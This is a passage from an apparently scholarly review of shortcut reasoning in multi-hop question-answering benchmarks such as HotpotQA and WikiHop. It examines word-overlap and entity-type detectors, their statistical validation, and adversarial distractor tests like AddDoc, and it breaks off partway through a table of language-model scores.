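The rules could not sort the remaining 2%. The single-hop questions have the same form as the question about Iron Maiden and AC/DC that Yang and colleagues had warned against, in which ruling out one name leaves only the other. Jiang and Bansal overlooked this form when they assumed that no comparison question could be answered from one document. They reasoned that an article about one person rarely mentions how that person compares with another.

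The rules probably undercount multi-hop questions. They classify "Are Cardinal Health and Kansas City Southern located in the same state?" as context-dependent, but the reader needs to know where both companies are located. Yang and colleagues had recommended this kind of question because it requires both paragraphs. The rules also classify every question about what two entities have in common as single-hop. But if one person was both a writer and a director, the reader needs the other paragraph to know which occupation they shared. The model scored 56.16 on the context-dependent questions, barely higher than on the multi-hop ones, which also suggests that many context-dependent questions require both paragraphs.

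Comparison questions make up about 21% of the development set. In the two classifications, 45% of comparison questions and 27% of the others need several hops with the paragraphs supplied, which gives about 31% overall (0.79 × 27% + 0.21 × 45%). Counting all the context-dependent questions as multi-hop raises the estimate to about 38%.

### A narrower definition of a shortcut

Jiang and Bansal inspected 50 randomly chosen bridge questions from the development set and found that 26 had a word-overlap shortcut that bypasses the first hop, as in the Schmeichel example. Min and colleagues asked more broadly whether a question could be answered in a single hop by any route, including entity type.

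The two papers disagree about the Corliss Archer question. Min and colleagues use it to illustrate weak distractors. Jiang and Bansal say a shortcut is harder to find for this question, because "What government position" offers few words to match and a distractor could easily mention someone else's position. A paragraph about an ambassador who never acted would mislead a reader searching for "government position", but not one looking for an actress.

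Fifty questions give only a rough estimate. A standard 95% range for a proportion *p* in a sample of *n*, the Wilson interval, is

(*p* + *z*²/2*n* ± *z*√(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n* + *z*²/4*n*²)) / (1 + *z*²/*n*), with *z* = 1.96.

For 26 out of 50, this gives roughly 38% to 65%. For the 69 single-hop questions out of 100, it gives 59% to 77%. The ranges overlap, and the 17-point difference is about two standard errors, so chance could explain much of it. The broader definition should also produce a higher figure. For the 27 multi-hop questions, the range is 19% to 36%, far below the 92% that Yang and colleagues reported.

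### How far the judgments can be trusted

These ranges account only for sampling error and assume that every question was classified correctly. Neither Min and colleagues nor Jiang and Bansal report how many people classified the questions or how often they agreed. Those people were also looking for shortcuts and probably knew the answers, which makes shortcuts easier to see. The readers in the human study had to find the answers themselves, so their scores are better evidence that people can use the shortcuts in practice.

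In *A Framework for Evaluation of Machine Reading Comprehension Gold Standards*, Schlegel, Valentino and colleagues (2020) report an agreement of 0.88 between two annotators, measured as F1 between their sets of labels. One author labelled 50 HotpotQA questions and a second checked a fifth of the sample. But the labels also covered grammar, background knowledge and the correctness of the answer, so the figure does not show how well the two agreed on whether a question needed several hops.

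Schlegel and colleagues judged 16% of the reference answers debatable. For some questions, a distractor paragraph happened to contain a more precise answer than the paragraph the crowd worker had used. Such errors lower human scores even when no paragraph is missing.

The closest measure of agreement comes from WikiHop. Welbl and colleagues showed crowd workers a fact and the chain of documents leading to it, without distractors, and asked whether one document was enough. Three workers judged each case. When the majority thought the fact followed, or probably followed, from the documents, the majority also thought one document was enough in 44.1% of cases. Welbl and colleagues checked 100 questions themselves and found that 9% needed only one document.

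Agreement among the workers, measured by Fleiss' kappa, was 0.281. Kappa is (*P*<sub>o</sub> − *P*<sub>e</sub>)/(1 − *P*<sub>e</sub>), where *P*<sub>o</sub> is the observed agreement and *P*<sub>e</sub> is the agreement expected by chance. A value of 0.281 means that the workers' agreement was only 28% of the way from chance to perfect agreement.

One of the facts was that Witold Cichy is a citizen of Poland. The first document calls Cichy a Polish footballer born in Wodzisław Śląski, and the second places that town in southern Poland. An annotator who takes "Polish" to imply citizenship needs only the first document, while a stricter annotator may want the second as well. Trivedi and colleagues (2020) acknowledge in *Is Multihop QA in DIRE Condition?* that what counts as meaningfully combining facts is "somewhat subjective". Different groups of annotators may therefore arrive at different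 percentages for the same questions.

### A faulty question or poor distractors?

According to Min and colleagues, the 35 questions with weak distractors might become multi-hop if the context contained better ones, but the 26 with redundant evidence and the 8 that were single-hop as written would remain answerable in one hop whatever the context. By this count, the fault lies in the question itself for about half of the single-hop bridge questions and in the distractors for the rest.

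Whether better distractors exist depends on how specific the question is. Schlegel and colleagues cite a question that asks for the 2010 population of a city near Marietta Air Force Station. Among the ten passages, only the sentence with the answer contains "2010". Distractors with the same year are easy to find, since Wikipedia gives 2010 census figures for many other American cities. The Schmeichel question is harder to repair, because few people can have received an honour from the IFFHS in 1992. Jiang and Bansal used an invented honour to block the shortcut. If no real distractor exists, the question is too specific, even if an invented one removes the shortcut.

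Some questions can be answered from a single paragraph, and adding invented text cannot fix them. Jiang and Bansal cite "Who produced the film that was Jennifer Kent's directorial debut?" The paragraph about *The Babadook* states both that it was Kent's debut and who produced it. An added paragraph naming a different producer for Kent's debut would contradict the original, and one about another director's debut would not answer the question.

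Jiang and Bansal advise writers to keep the last step of a question from being too specific. The *MuSiQue* paper likewise attributes shortcuts to over-specific sub-questions, as well as to insufficient distractors. Its example from HotpotQA asks for the famous satirical novel by the author of *Armageddon in Retrospect* (Kurt Vonnegut). Only one person in the context is best known for a satirical novel, so the reader can answer without identifying the author. If the question asked only for the novel the author was best known for, the shortcut would be easier to block, because almost any novelist could serve as a distractor.

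In a test that uses the original ten paragraphs, a correct answer is equally weak evidence of multi-hop reasoning whether the question or the distractors are at fault. The distinction matters to anyone reusing the questions, because those with weak distractors are worth keeping with a new context, while the others need rewriting or removal. With current models, even a sound question and good distractors may not be enough to test multi-hop reasoning. Tao and colleagues distinguish evidence that is necessary because the remaining text cannot establish the answer from evidence that a particular model needs. A model that remembers that the bonobo was once called the pygmy chimpanzee may not need the bonobo paragraph, even if the context describes many other animals.

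## Automatic detectors and how their thresholds were set

The counts so far come from samples of 50 or 100 questions because reading questions by hand is slow. A detector is an automatic rule that labels a question as containing a given shortcut, and it can check a whole dataset in minutes. But its designers first have to turn a judgment such as "this sentence repeats the question" into a numerical threshold, and the final count can depend heavily on the threshold they choose.

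### A rule for word overlap

In *Analyzing the Effectiveness of the Underlying Reasoning Tasks in Multi-hop Question Answering*, Ho, Nguyen and colleagues (2023) wrote such a rule for bridge questions. These four researchers, who also built 2WikiMultiHopQA, wanted to know whether a model takes fewer shortcuts if it also learns to predict the reasoning steps, so they first had to identify the shortcuts in their data. The rule has four steps.

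1. Take the five words immediately before the answer and the five immediately after it.
2. Delete the stopwords, which are very common words such as "the", "in" and "with". Call the remaining set *S*.
3. Let *O* be the set of words in *S* that also occur in the question.
4. Flag the question if *O* has at least two words and |*O*|/|*S*| is at least 0.65, where |*O*| and |*S*| are the numbers of words in the two sets.

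Ho and colleagues chose these numbers by checking the rule against 40 examples they had labelled themselves. A threshold of 0.65 gives the same results as two-thirds, because *S* has at most ten words and no ratio between 5/8 and 2/3 is possible with so few. The question must contain two of the words if *S* has two or three, and four if *S* has five.

Ho and colleagues ran the rule on the development sets of HotpotQA-small and 2WikiMultiHopQA. HotpotQA-small contains 4,588 HotpotQA questions for which crowd workers had written out the reasoning steps. The rule flagged 151 of the 715 bridge questions (21.1%) in the HotpotQA-small development set and 56 of 5,791 (1.0%) in the 2WikiMultiHopQA one. Ho and colleagues concluded that the word-overlap shortcut is common in HotpotQA-small but not in 2WikiMultiHopQA.

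The total of 5,791 bridge questions looks wrong. It is 46.0% of the 12,576 questions in the 2WikiMultiHopQA development set, and elsewhere the paper gives 46.0% as the share of comparison questions, which would leave about 6,785 bridge questions. If only the total is mistaken, the rate becomes 0.8% and the conclusion stands. But if the program ran on the comparison questions by accident, the 1.0% does not describe bridge questions. The rule would rarely flag a comparison question like "Who was born first, Albert Einstein or Abraham Lincoln?", because the words next to Lincoln's name in the paragraph are mostly his dates.

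A low rate would also be unsurprising for the bridge questions, because the development set contains only questions that a single-hop model had failed on. That filter probably removed many questions with an obvious word match, so this set can't show how common the shortcut is in the rest of the dataset.

### One question, several verdicts

Chen and Durrett illustrated word overlap with a question about the Oberoi family's hotel company. The question begins "The Oberoi family is part of a hotel company" and asks in what city the company "has a head office". The answer is in the sentence "The Oberoi Group is a hotel company with its head office in Delhi."

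The five words before "Delhi" are "with its head office in". Without the stopwords, *S* is "head, office". Both words occur in the question, so the ratio is 1 and the rule flags the question.

This assumes that the window stops at the full stop. The full paragraph appears in *BRIEF* (2024), which reuses the question as a sample in a prompt for writing new questions. The next sentence begins "Founded in 1934, the company". If the window continues into that sentence, *S* gains "founded", "1934" and "company", of which only "company" occurs in the question. The ratio becomes 3/5, or 0.60, and the rule does not flag the question. Ho and colleagues do not specify whether the window may cross into another sentence.

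Rewording the end of the sentence has a similar effect. If it read "its head office in Delhi, India's crowded capital", *S* would gain three words that are not in the question, and the ratio would fall to 2/5. The shortcut would be just as easy to use, because a reader could still search for "head office". The five-word window also leaves out the matching words "Oberoi", "hotel" and "company" at the start of the sentence. In the whole original sentence, excluding the answer, five of the six content words occur in the question.

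Other detectors compare sentences by their word overlap with the question. Sugawara, Inui and colleagues (2018), in *What Makes Reading Comprehension Questions Easier?*, studied 12 datasets, including WikiHop. Their program drops stopwords, reduces the question's words to their stems so that "hotel" matches "hotels", and counts how often these words appear in each sentence. It then checks whether the sentence with the highest count contains the answer. Shinoda, Sugawara and Aizawa (2022), in *Which Shortcut Solution Do Question Answering Models Prefer to Learn?*, instead chose the sentence that shares the longest unbroken run of words with the question.

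The two supporting paragraphs of the Oberoi question contain three sentences. The Delhi sentence, which contains the answer, ranks first because it shares five different words with the question, while the others share three each. If the program counts every repetition of "Oberoi", "family" and "hotels", all three sentences tie at five. The longest run of words shared with the question is "The Oberoi family is", which comes from a sentence without the answer. If the program drops stopwords before looking for runs, the longest is "hotel company head office", which comes from the Delhi sentence.

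| Rule | Variant | Result | Shortcut? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Words near the answer | Window stops at the full stop | 2/2 = 1.00 | Yes |
| Words near the answer | Window continues | 3/5 = 0.60 | No |
| Words near the answer | Three unmatched words added | 2/5 = 0.40 | No |
| Most shared words | Each word counts once | 5 against 3 and 3 | Yes |
| Most shared words | Every occurrence counts | All three tie at 5 | Unclear |
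| Longest shared run | All words count | 3 words against 4 | No |
| Longest shared run | Stopwords dropped | 4 words against 2 | Yes |

This question is a standard example of the word-overlap shortcut, yet each rule can miss it because of a detail that a short description might omit. One question isn't enough to determine which rule is best overall.

### What the rule overlooks

The five-word rule also ignores the distractors. For example, one multi-hop question from Min and colleagues asks for the city of the university where Ralph Hefferline taught psychology, and includes the words "a university that is located in". If the right paragraph describes "a private university located in New York City", *S* is "private, university, located", and the rule flags the question because two of the three words match. But the distractors describe other universities and could each match just as well,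 so the overlap doesn't single out the answer. Adding or removing distractors can create or remove the shortcut, but it never changes the rule's decision. Both sentence rules avoid this problem because a sentence from a distractor can score highest.

Paraphrases cause the opposite error. If the Oberoi sentence ended "with its headquarters in Delhi", *S* would be "company, headquarters". Only "company" occurs in the question, so the rule would not flag it. A model that has learned that "headquarters" means "head office" could still find the sentence directly.

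On the bonobo question, the rule compares the words around "pygmy chimpanzee" with a question about the former name of the animal that the Lomako reserve protects. With a typical stopword list, *S* is "Pan, paniscus, formerly, called, less, often, dwarf", and none of these words occurs in the question. The rule requires identical words, so it doesn't match "formerly" with "former", but even if it did, the ratio would be only 1/7. The rule correctly leaves this question unflagged, since it has no word-overlap shortcut. However, an unflagged question may have another shortcut. This one can be answered in one hop because only one of the ten paragraphs is about an animal.

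### What 40 examples can establish

For a detector, precision is the share of flagged questions that really have the shortcut, and recall is the share of questions with the shortcut that the detector flags. Ho and colleagues report neither. Without them, nobody can convert the 21.1% into an estimate of how common the shortcut is, because

true share = flagged share × precision / recall.

If the rule had 90% precision and 50% recall, the true share of questions with the shortcut would be 38%. With 60% precision and 90% recall, it would be 14%. Jiang and Bansal checked 50 questions by hand and found the shortcut in 26. That would fit a recall of about 40% or less, although they may also have used a broader definition.

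Ho and colleagues said they focused on position bias instead because the small size of HotpotQA-small created uncertainty. But the sampling error is modest, with a 95% Wilson interval of 18% to 24% for 151 out of 715. The rule's precision and recall are a much larger source of uncertainty.

The 40 labelled examples are too few to settle the matter. For comparison, in *Why Machine Reading Comprehension Models Learn Shortcuts?*, Lai, Zhang and colleagues (2021) wrote rules to produce questions with known shortcuts. They checked 40 of these questions by hand and found that the shortcut worked for 36, or 90%, with a 95% interval of 77% to 96%. Even if it had worked for all 40, the lower limit would have been only 91%.

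Recall is even harder to measure, because only the examples that contain the shortcut count. If eight of the 40 examples contained it and a rule found seven, its recall would be 88%, with a confidence interval of 53% to 98%. These calculations also assume that the examples weren't used to tune the rule, but Ho and colleagues chose their thresholds to suit the same 40. A rule usually does better on the examples used to tune it than on others.

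An adequate validation would need two separate sets of labelled examples. Researchers would choose the window, the minimum number of matches and the threshold on one set, then measure precision and recall on the other with those settings unchanged. Two people would label every example independently, seeing all ten paragraphs but not the rule's output. The researchers would report the agreement between the two, for example as a kappa value.

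The test examples should include enough flagged questions. A random 200 of the 5,791 questions in 2WikiMultiHopQA would contain about two, so it would be better to check all 56 flagged questions. On HotpotQA-small, researchers could check all 151 flagged questions and a random 200 of the other 564. If 90% of the flags are correct, about 136 flagged questions have the shortcut. If 10% of the unflagged questions also have it, the rule has missed about 56 and its recall is 71%. If 30% do, it has missed about 169 and its recall is 45%. A sample of 200 unflagged questions is large enough to tell these cases apart.

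A sensitivity check would repeat the count with other settings, such as windows of three and ten words, thresholds from 0.5 to 0.8, and windows that do or don't cross a full stop. The exact settings would hardly matter if the flagged share stayed near 21%, but they would largely determine the count if it ranged from 10% to 40%.

### Detecting the entity-type shortcut

Sugawara and colleagues looked for entity-type shortcuts by giving BiDAF, a trained reading-comprehension model, only the first one, two or four words of each question. If a question starts with "When" and the text contains only one date, the first word is enough to find the answer. The table gives BiDAF's F1 scores.

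| Words of the question | SQuAD | WikiHop |
|---|---|---|
| All | 77.2 | 49.3 |
| First four | 44.6 | 49.1 |
| First two | 25.0 | 48.0 |
| First one | 14.9 | 47.5 |

On WikiHop, the model lost less than two points when each question was cut to its first word. WikiHop questions are database entries, and the first word is the whole relation, such as "country_of_citizenship". The rest names the person or thing the question is about, so the model did almost as well without that name.

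Sugawara and colleagues also labelled 720 questions by hand, 60 of them from WikiHop, and found a single candidate answer in only three of the 60. Their test with BiDAF therefore doesn't show that nearly half of the WikiHop questions have only one candidate of the right type. The first word may also lead the model to typical wording near the answer, which Sugawara and colleagues acknowledge, or to a common answer such as the United Kingdom. The test detects questions that BiDAF can answer from the first words, for whatever reason, and its results depend on the model. *A Survey on Measuring and Mitigating Reasoning Shortcuts in Machine Reading Comprehension* (Ho, Meissner and colleagues, 2022) describes a 2020 follow-up by Sen and Saffari, who found that BERT, too, could answer questions without most of their words.

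Word overlap explains little of the WikiHop result. The sentence most similar to the question contained the answer for 76.3% of SQuAD questions but 4.2% of WikiHop questions. WikiHop questions average fewer than four words and come with 57 sentences.

Sugawara and colleagues combined the two tests to define a "hard" subset of each dataset. A question is hard if BiDAF gets no credit when given only the question's first two words, and if the sentence most similar to the question lacks the answer. WikiHop's hard subset contains 36.9% of its questions, and BiDAF scored 2.6 F1 on them when given the full question. This low score is largely a result of how the subset was defined. BiDAF scores almost the same with two words as with the full question, so removing the questions it solved with two words leaves mostly questions that it also fails with the full question.

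The hand labels are better evidence because the annotators did not know which subset a question came from. Eight of the ten valid hard questions from WikiHop required combining sentences, compared with eight of the 14 valid easy ones. The difference is in the expected direction, but the sample is very small. The annotators also judged 13 of the 30 hard questions unsolvable from the text, so the filter had selected faulty questions as well as difficult ones. Sugawara and colleagues advise against using the hard subsets as new benchmarks because the filtering may introduce new biases.

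Shinoda and colleagues detect the entity-type shortcut with spaCy rather than a question-answering model. SpaCy is a program that labels the named entities in a text as people, places, organisations and so on. A question has the shortcut if its answer is the only entity of its type in the text.

Unlike the five-word overlap rule, this rule takes the distractors into account. Delhi is the only city in the two supporting paragraphs of the Oberoi question, so the rule would flag the question if the context contained only those paragraphs. If one distractor mentioned Mumbai, the rule would no longer flag the question.

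But the rule's entity types are broad. Min and colleagues found that only one actress in the context of the Corliss Archer question had held a government position, a distinction that the label "person" doesn't capture. Shinoda and colleagues also exclude answers that are not named entities. "Pygmy chimpanzee" is an ordinary noun phrase, so they would probably exclude the bonobo question before applying the rule. The rule is therefore likely to miss many of the shortcuts that people find by hand.

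### Which shortcuts models learn first

A detector finds shortcuts in the data, but a model may not learn all of them equally well. Shinoda and colleagues used their rules to compare word matching, type matching, and a position shortcut in which the answer is in the first sentence. They trained BERT and RoBERTa, a 2019 successor to BERT, on questions where all three shortcuts worked, then tested the models on questions where only one worked.

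The models scored highest on questions where only the position shortcut worked, and most of their improvement on these questions came in the first few hundred training steps. They also scored better on questions where word matching or type matching worked than on those where no shortcut did, so they had learned a mixture of shortcuts.

To measure how easy each shortcut is to learn, Shinoda and colleagues estimated a description length. They divided a set of training questions into successive portions, trained a model on the portions so far, and had it predict the answers in the next one. The total cost in bits is

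*L* = Σ −log₂ *p*(*y*<sub>n</sub> | *x*<sub>n</sub>),

where *p* is the probability that the model gives to the correct answer *y*<sub>n</sub> for input *x*<sub>n</sub>. An answer with a probability of one half costs one bit, and an answer with a probability of one eighth costs three. A model that learns quickly soon gives high probabilities to correct answers, so the total is lower. The table shows the cost in thousands of bits when only one shortcut works. NaturalQuestions is a dataset of questions that people typed into Google.

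| Shortcut | SQuAD, BERT | SQuAD, RoBERTa | NaturalQuestions, BERT | NaturalQuestions, RoBERTa |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Position | 4.65 | 4.22 | 6.28 | 5.37 |
| Word matching | 4.94 | 3.73 | 12.24 | 9.08 |
| Type matching | 5.75 | 4.52 | 11.76 | 8.83 |

Position was the easiest shortcut to learn in three of the four cases, but RoBERTa on SQuAD learned word matching more easily. Whether word matching or type matching was easier to learn differed between the datasets.

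The researchers then added training questions on which a shortcut fails. When such questions made up 70% of the training set, the models did equally well whether or not the position shortcut worked. For word and type matching, a gap between the two kinds of question remained at almost every proportion. Shinoda and colleagues infer that rebalancing the training data isn't enough to remove these two shortcuts. Another possible explanation is that questions whose wording matches the text, or that have only one candidate answer, are easier even for a model that reads properly. SQuAD and NaturalQuestions are not multi-hop datasets, so the results may not carry over to bridge questions.

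Lai and colleagues tried to separate the shortcut from the difficulty of the question by making two versions of each SQuAD question. For word matching, they started with questions that shared at least 75% of their content words with the answer sentence. They paraphrased that sentence by machine-translating it into German, Chinese and back into English, and kept the example only if the overlap fell to 25% or less. The challenging version contains only the paraphrase, while the shortcut version also contains the original sentence. Using two thresholds excludes the borderline cases, which would fall on one side or the other of a single threshold such as 0.65.

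They made a similar set for type matching. For the shortcut version, they deleted sentences that mentioned other entities of the right type, so the passage for a "who" question mentioned only one person.

On the type-matching set, BERT reached 90 F1 on its training questions after 250 steps with the shortcut versions and 350 with the challenging ones. The shortcut versions also required less of BERT's capacity. When Lai and colleagues blocked part of its last layer, 96 active units were enough for 91 F1 on the shortcut versions, but the challenging versions took 384. The word-matching set showed the same pattern.

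The proportion of shortcuts in the training data also mattered. BiDAF scored 69 F1 on challenging type-matching questions if it had trained only on such questions, but 55 if 90% of its training questions had the shortcut. Lai and colleagues suggest that this follows from how models train. Training adjusts a model to reduce its average error, which in the second case is

average error = 0.9 × error on shortcut questions + 0.1 × error on challenging questions.

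Learning the shortcut removes most of the error early. The challenging questions then have little influence, because they contribute only a tenth of the total. The training curves are consistent with this but don't prove it. If this explanation is right, 2WikiMultiHopQA has a similar problem, since about 92% of its training questions have single-hop solutions. But Lai and colleagues tested whether models learn to recognise a paraphrase, which is a different skill from connecting two paragraphs.

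All these models learned from the benchmark's own training questions. Current language models often answer without such training, and some of their shortcuts come from elsewhere. *Opening the Black Box* (2026), a survey of multi-step reasoning research, describes "factual shortcuts", in which a model links the first entity in a chain directly to the last and skips the bridge entity. In one study it covers, performance fell by nearly a factor of three after the researchers removed these direct links. A rule that compares the question with the passage can't find such a shortcut, because the link is in the model, not the text.

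*Hop, Skip, and Overthink* (2025) instead used manual classification of errors in six language models' written reasoning on HotpotQA, 2WikiMultiHopQA and MuSiQue. This can reveal a wrong step behind a correct answer. It is less useful for detecting factual shortcuts, since a model that already has the answer may still write out a valid chain of reasoning.

### Whether any dataset prevented the entity-type shortcut

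Ho and colleagues left the entity-type shortcut out of their 2023 experiments because, they wrote, no dataset at the time could prevent it. The only evidence they cite for this is the study by Min and colleagues, which covers only HotpotQA.

Several researchers had tried to prevent questions from being answerable by entity type alone. Welbl and colleagues chose WikiHop's wrong candidates from entities that answer the same relation in other facts. For a question about a country, these were entities recorded as countries elsewhere. But the program also had to reach each candidate by following hyperlinks, so some questions, such as the one about Navarro's employer, had no plausible wrong candidates.

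Ho and colleagues had used entity types to choose distractors for 2WikiMultiHopQA in 2020. This should weaken the shortcut, but they did not measure by how much in either their 2020 or their 2023 paper. Min and colleagues had also tried type-matched distractors on HotpotQA, which lowered their single-paragraph model's score until they retrained it. MuSiQue, which excludes questions that models could answer without all the steps, was available by 2023. Ho and colleagues did not test it because only 212 of its 2,417 development questions had reasoning steps in the form they needed.

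Their statement is probably true if "prevent" means that no question in the dataset has the shortcut. But by that standard, no dataset prevented position bias either, and they studied that bias by altering their test questions to weaken it. They could have done the same for entity types by adding paragraphs with competing answers. The 2022 survey makes a more defensible claim when it lists the lack of public challenge sets as one of its two main concerns. Challenge sets are test sets built around a particular difficulty, such as a known shortcut.

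The omission matters most for HotpotQA-small. Because that dataset is small, Ho and colleagues gave the model only the supporting paragraphs, without distractors. With two paragraphs instead of ten, the answer is much more likely to be the only entity of its type, as Delhi is in the Oberoi question. Their model could have relied on entity type throughout, and a test that only shifts the answer's position would not have detected it.

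## Adding misleading documents to the test

Researchers can test whether a trained model uses a shortcut by adding text that makes the shortcut lead to a wrong answer. A second paragraph containing the question's words should mislead a model that only looks for those words, but a reader who has worked through both hops can still tell which paragraph is right. Robin Jia and Percy Liang tried this on SQuAD in 2017 by adding single misleading sentences. Jiang and Bansal extended the idea to whole paragraphs for HotpotQA with a program they called AddDoc.

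### How AddDoc makes a fake paragraph

In their main example, the question is where the company that employed the singer Sachin Warrier as a software engineer has its headquarters. One supporting paragraph names the employer, Tata Consultancy Services, and the other gives its headquarters as Mumbai. No distractor mentions a headquarters, so a reader can find "Mumbai" by looking only for the word "headquarters". AddDoc blocks this shortcut in four steps.

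1. It copies the supporting paragraph that contains the answer, in this case the one about Tata.
2. It replaces the answer in the copy. The program looks up the ten words closest to "Mumbai" in GloVe, a set of word vectors in which words with similar uses lie close together. It picks one that doesn't share a run of more than three letters with the original, so "Mumbai" becomes "Delhi". If no word qualifies, it takes an answer from another question. In a longer answer it changes only one word, which is how "World's Best Goalkeeper" became "World's Best Defender".
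3. It replaces the bridge entity. Without this step, the copy would place Tata's headquarters in Delhi and contradict the original. The program swaps the title for one drawn at random from the dataset, and "Tata Consultancy Services" becomes "Valencia Street Circuit". If the copy mentions the title of the other supporting paragraph, the program replaces that too.
4. It balances the titles. The name "Valencia Street Circuit" would otherwise occur in no other paragraph, so a model trained on such examples could learn to ignore any paragraph with an isolated title. For each fake, the program therefore adds a real paragraph that mentions the fake's title.

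The finished fake paragraph describes "Valencia Street Circuit Limited" as an Indian IT company headquartered in "Delhi, Maharashtra". It matches the question's wording as well as the real one does, but nothing connects it with Warrier. The model that Jiang and Bansal tested answered "Delhi".

Models trained without the fourth step did equally well on the balanced test, so they had apparently not learned to use the titles. Jiang and Bansal kept the step in case later models did.

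Each added paragraph replaces an original distractor, so the context stays at ten paragraphs. The main test adds four fakes, at random positions, for each supporting paragraph that contains the answer. If each fake has one companion, the eight new paragraphs replace all eight original distractors. The companions only have to mention a random title, such as the name of a racing circuit, so they are probably easier to rule out than the distractors they replace. Any drop in scores should therefore come from the fakes.

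### Scores with and without the fakes

Jiang and Bansal tested four models. The baseline is a strong 2018 system from the HotpotQA paper. Their own two-hop model focuses on a different part of the question at each hop and learns to predict the bridge entity. Each of these also has a version that learns to mark the supporting sentences. They report exact match (EM) because a fake answer often shares words with the real one.

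| Model | Original test | Test with fakes | Original test, after retraining | Test with fakes, after retraining |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 42.32 | 26.67 | 41.55 | 37.65 |
| Baseline, marks supporting sentences | 43.12 | 34.00 | 45.12 | 44.65 |
| Two-hop model | 47.68 | 34.71 | 45.71 | 40.72 |
| Two-hop model, marks supporting sentences | 46.41 | 32.30 | 47.08 | 46.87 |

The baseline's score fell by more than a third, from 42.32 to 26.67. AddDoc leaves comparison questions unchanged, about 21% of the test, so the drop on the altered questions must have been larger. If the score on comparison questions stayed the same, the score on the rest fell by about 20 points (15.65/0.79).

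Training the baseline to mark the supporting sentences reduced its loss from 15.65 points to 9.12. Jiang and Bansal suggest that this training makes the model search for the evidence that completes the first hop. But the same training slightly increased the two-hop model's loss, from 12.97 points to 14.11, so their explanation is at best incomplete.

They also checked whether the misleading documents made any questions unanswerable. A misleading document could contradict the real answer if something other than a title still linked it to the other supporting paragraph. They found no contradictions in the 50 altered examples they inspected. With a sample that small, the true rate of contradictions could still be as high as 7%, but even that could not account for a 20-point loss.

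### Real paragraphs chosen to fool a model

Min and colleagues replaced the distractors with real paragraphs from Wikipedia. For each question, they took the 50 paragraphs most similar to it by tf-idf and ran single-paragraph BERT on each. They then chose the eight with the lowest *y*<sub>empty</sub>, which the model rated most likely to contain the answer. Fewer than 10% of these were among the original distractors. In a second version, they first kept only those of the 50 candidates that matched the entity type of the supporting paragraphs.

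They also made new distractors for the training questions and retrained the model on them.

| Distractors in the test | F1, original training | F1, retrained |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 67.08 | 59.12 |
| Chosen to fool the model | 46.84 | 60.10 |
| Chosen to fool the model, matched by type | 40.73 | 58.42 |

Before retraining, the chosen distractors lowered the model's score by about 20 points, and matching the entity type lowered it by another six. The second drop is consistent with the earlier finding that many questions have only one candidate of the right type. But the size of the first drop is weak evidence about HotpotQA, because Min and colleagues used the model's own mistakes to select the paragraphs, and almost any model would do worse on a test built that way.

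### Shortcut use or unfamiliar input?

A model may do worse on an altered test simply because the text is unlike its training data. The AddDoc contexts are strange. The Tata question, for example, now comes with several near-copies of the same paragraph, one of which describes a racing circuit as a software company.

The location of the errors suggests that the fake paragraphs did more than confuse the model. Jiang and Bansal looked at questions that the baseline answered correctly before they added the fakes and wrongly afterwards. In 96.3% of these failures, the predicted answer included text from at least one fake. A model that was merely confused would pick a fake about 40% of the time, since four of the ten paragraphs were fake. The 96.3% includes some cases where the model did not give the fake answer itself. The model predicts the start and end of an answer separately, and some predictions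 ran across several paragraphs.

The size of the loss also fits the word-overlap shortcut. Jiang and Bansal found the shortcut in 26 of 50 bridge questions. On those questions, a model that relied on it would have to guess among the real paragraph and its four copies, so it would keep about a fifth of its correct answers. If it lost nothing on the others, it would keep 0.52 × 0.2 + 0.48, or about 58%, of its correct answers on bridge questions overall. The baseline kept about 53%, assuming it originally scored the same on bridge and comparison questions. The 58% estimate is rough because, with a sample of only 50 questions, the figure could be anywhere from 48% to 70%.

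Even so, the errors don't prove that the model skipped the first hop. It might have linked Warrier to Tata but given that link too little weight against four paragraphs that matched the rest of the question. Jiang and Bansal do not report a control with fakes that are just as odd but don't match the question, such as altered copies of the distractors. If adding those hardly changed the scores, unfamiliar text could not be the reason for the original fall.

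A model that still answers correctly after fake documents are added has not necessarily reasoned in two hops. Some questions, like the one about Jennifer Kent's first film, do not require two hops, and adding fake documents cannot change that. Tests that remove a supporting paragraph show whether the model needed it, but AddDoc only shows whether a particular fake document misleads the model.

### What retraining changes

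Jiang and Bansal made AddDoc versions of the training questions, added 40% of them to the ordinary training set, and retrained all four models. The baseline regained about 70% of what it had lost, rising from 26.67 to 37.65 on the test with fake documents. The two models that mark supporting sentences ended up less than half a point below their scores on the original test.

In *Inoculation by Fine-Tuning*, Liu and colleagues (2019) proposed a way to interpret such recoveries. They continue training a model on a small number of examples from the difficult test, then measure its performance on both the original and difficult tests.

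- If the gap between the two scores closes, the original training data probably lacked variety.
- If the score on the difficult test stays low, the model is unable to adapt to that kind of example.
- If the score on the original test falls, the new examples conflict in some way with the old ones.

The AddDoc results mostly fit the first case, since the gap narrowed and scores on the original test changed little. This suggests that the models had used word overlap because nothing in HotpotQA's training data penalised it. Min and colleagues' results look more like the third case, since their retrained model scored 59.12 on the original distractors, eight points less than before. Both studies departed from the method by retraining on many more altered examples.

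A model's recovery after retraining doesn't show what it learned instead of the shortcut. Single-paragraph BERT cannot connect two paragraphs, yet retraining raised its score from 46.84 to 60.10 on the distractors chosen to fool it, so it must have found better clues within single paragraphs. Min and colleagues therefore treat the recovery as a sign that their new distractors were insufficient.

It is unclear what those clues were. The retrained model scored between 58 and 60 on all three sets of distractors, so the supposedly harder ones were no longer harder for it. It may have learned to avoid the features that the original model relied on, which would explain why it did better than the original on the new distractors and worse on the old ones.

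The models in the AddDoc study received all ten paragraphs together, so they could have learned to connect them, but they could also have learned to recognise fakes. Balancing the titles removes one clue that a paragraph is fake, but others remain, such as a company named after a racing circuit. Jiang and Bansal tested the retrained models on two variations. Placing the fakes at the start of the context made almost no difference. Using eight fakes instead of four lowered the baseline's score from 37.65 to 34.14 and that of the version that marks supporting sentences from 44.65 to 43.42. But the same program wrote all of these fakes, so any flaw they share would be present in each test. To rule out that the retrained models learned to recognise fakes, one would have to test them on fakes made by a different method.

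The same concern comes up in question answering more generally. *Improving QA Model Performance with Cartographic Inoculation* (2024) cites an earlier hypothesis that models retrained on a challenge set had overfitted to peculiarities of that set. It also says that most follow-up work on the method of Liu and colleagues was on a different task, deciding whether one sentence follows from another.

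### Plausible distractors for language models

Large language models usually answer HotpotQA questions without being trained on the dataset, so they may not share these weaknesses. In *Seemingly Plausible Distractors in Multi-Hop Reasoning*, Bhuiya, Schlegel and Winkler (2024) first tested three of these models on 2,000 AddDoc examples, and none scored lower with the fake documents added.

| Model | F1, original | F1, AddDoc |
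|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-13B | 50.3 | 51.7 |
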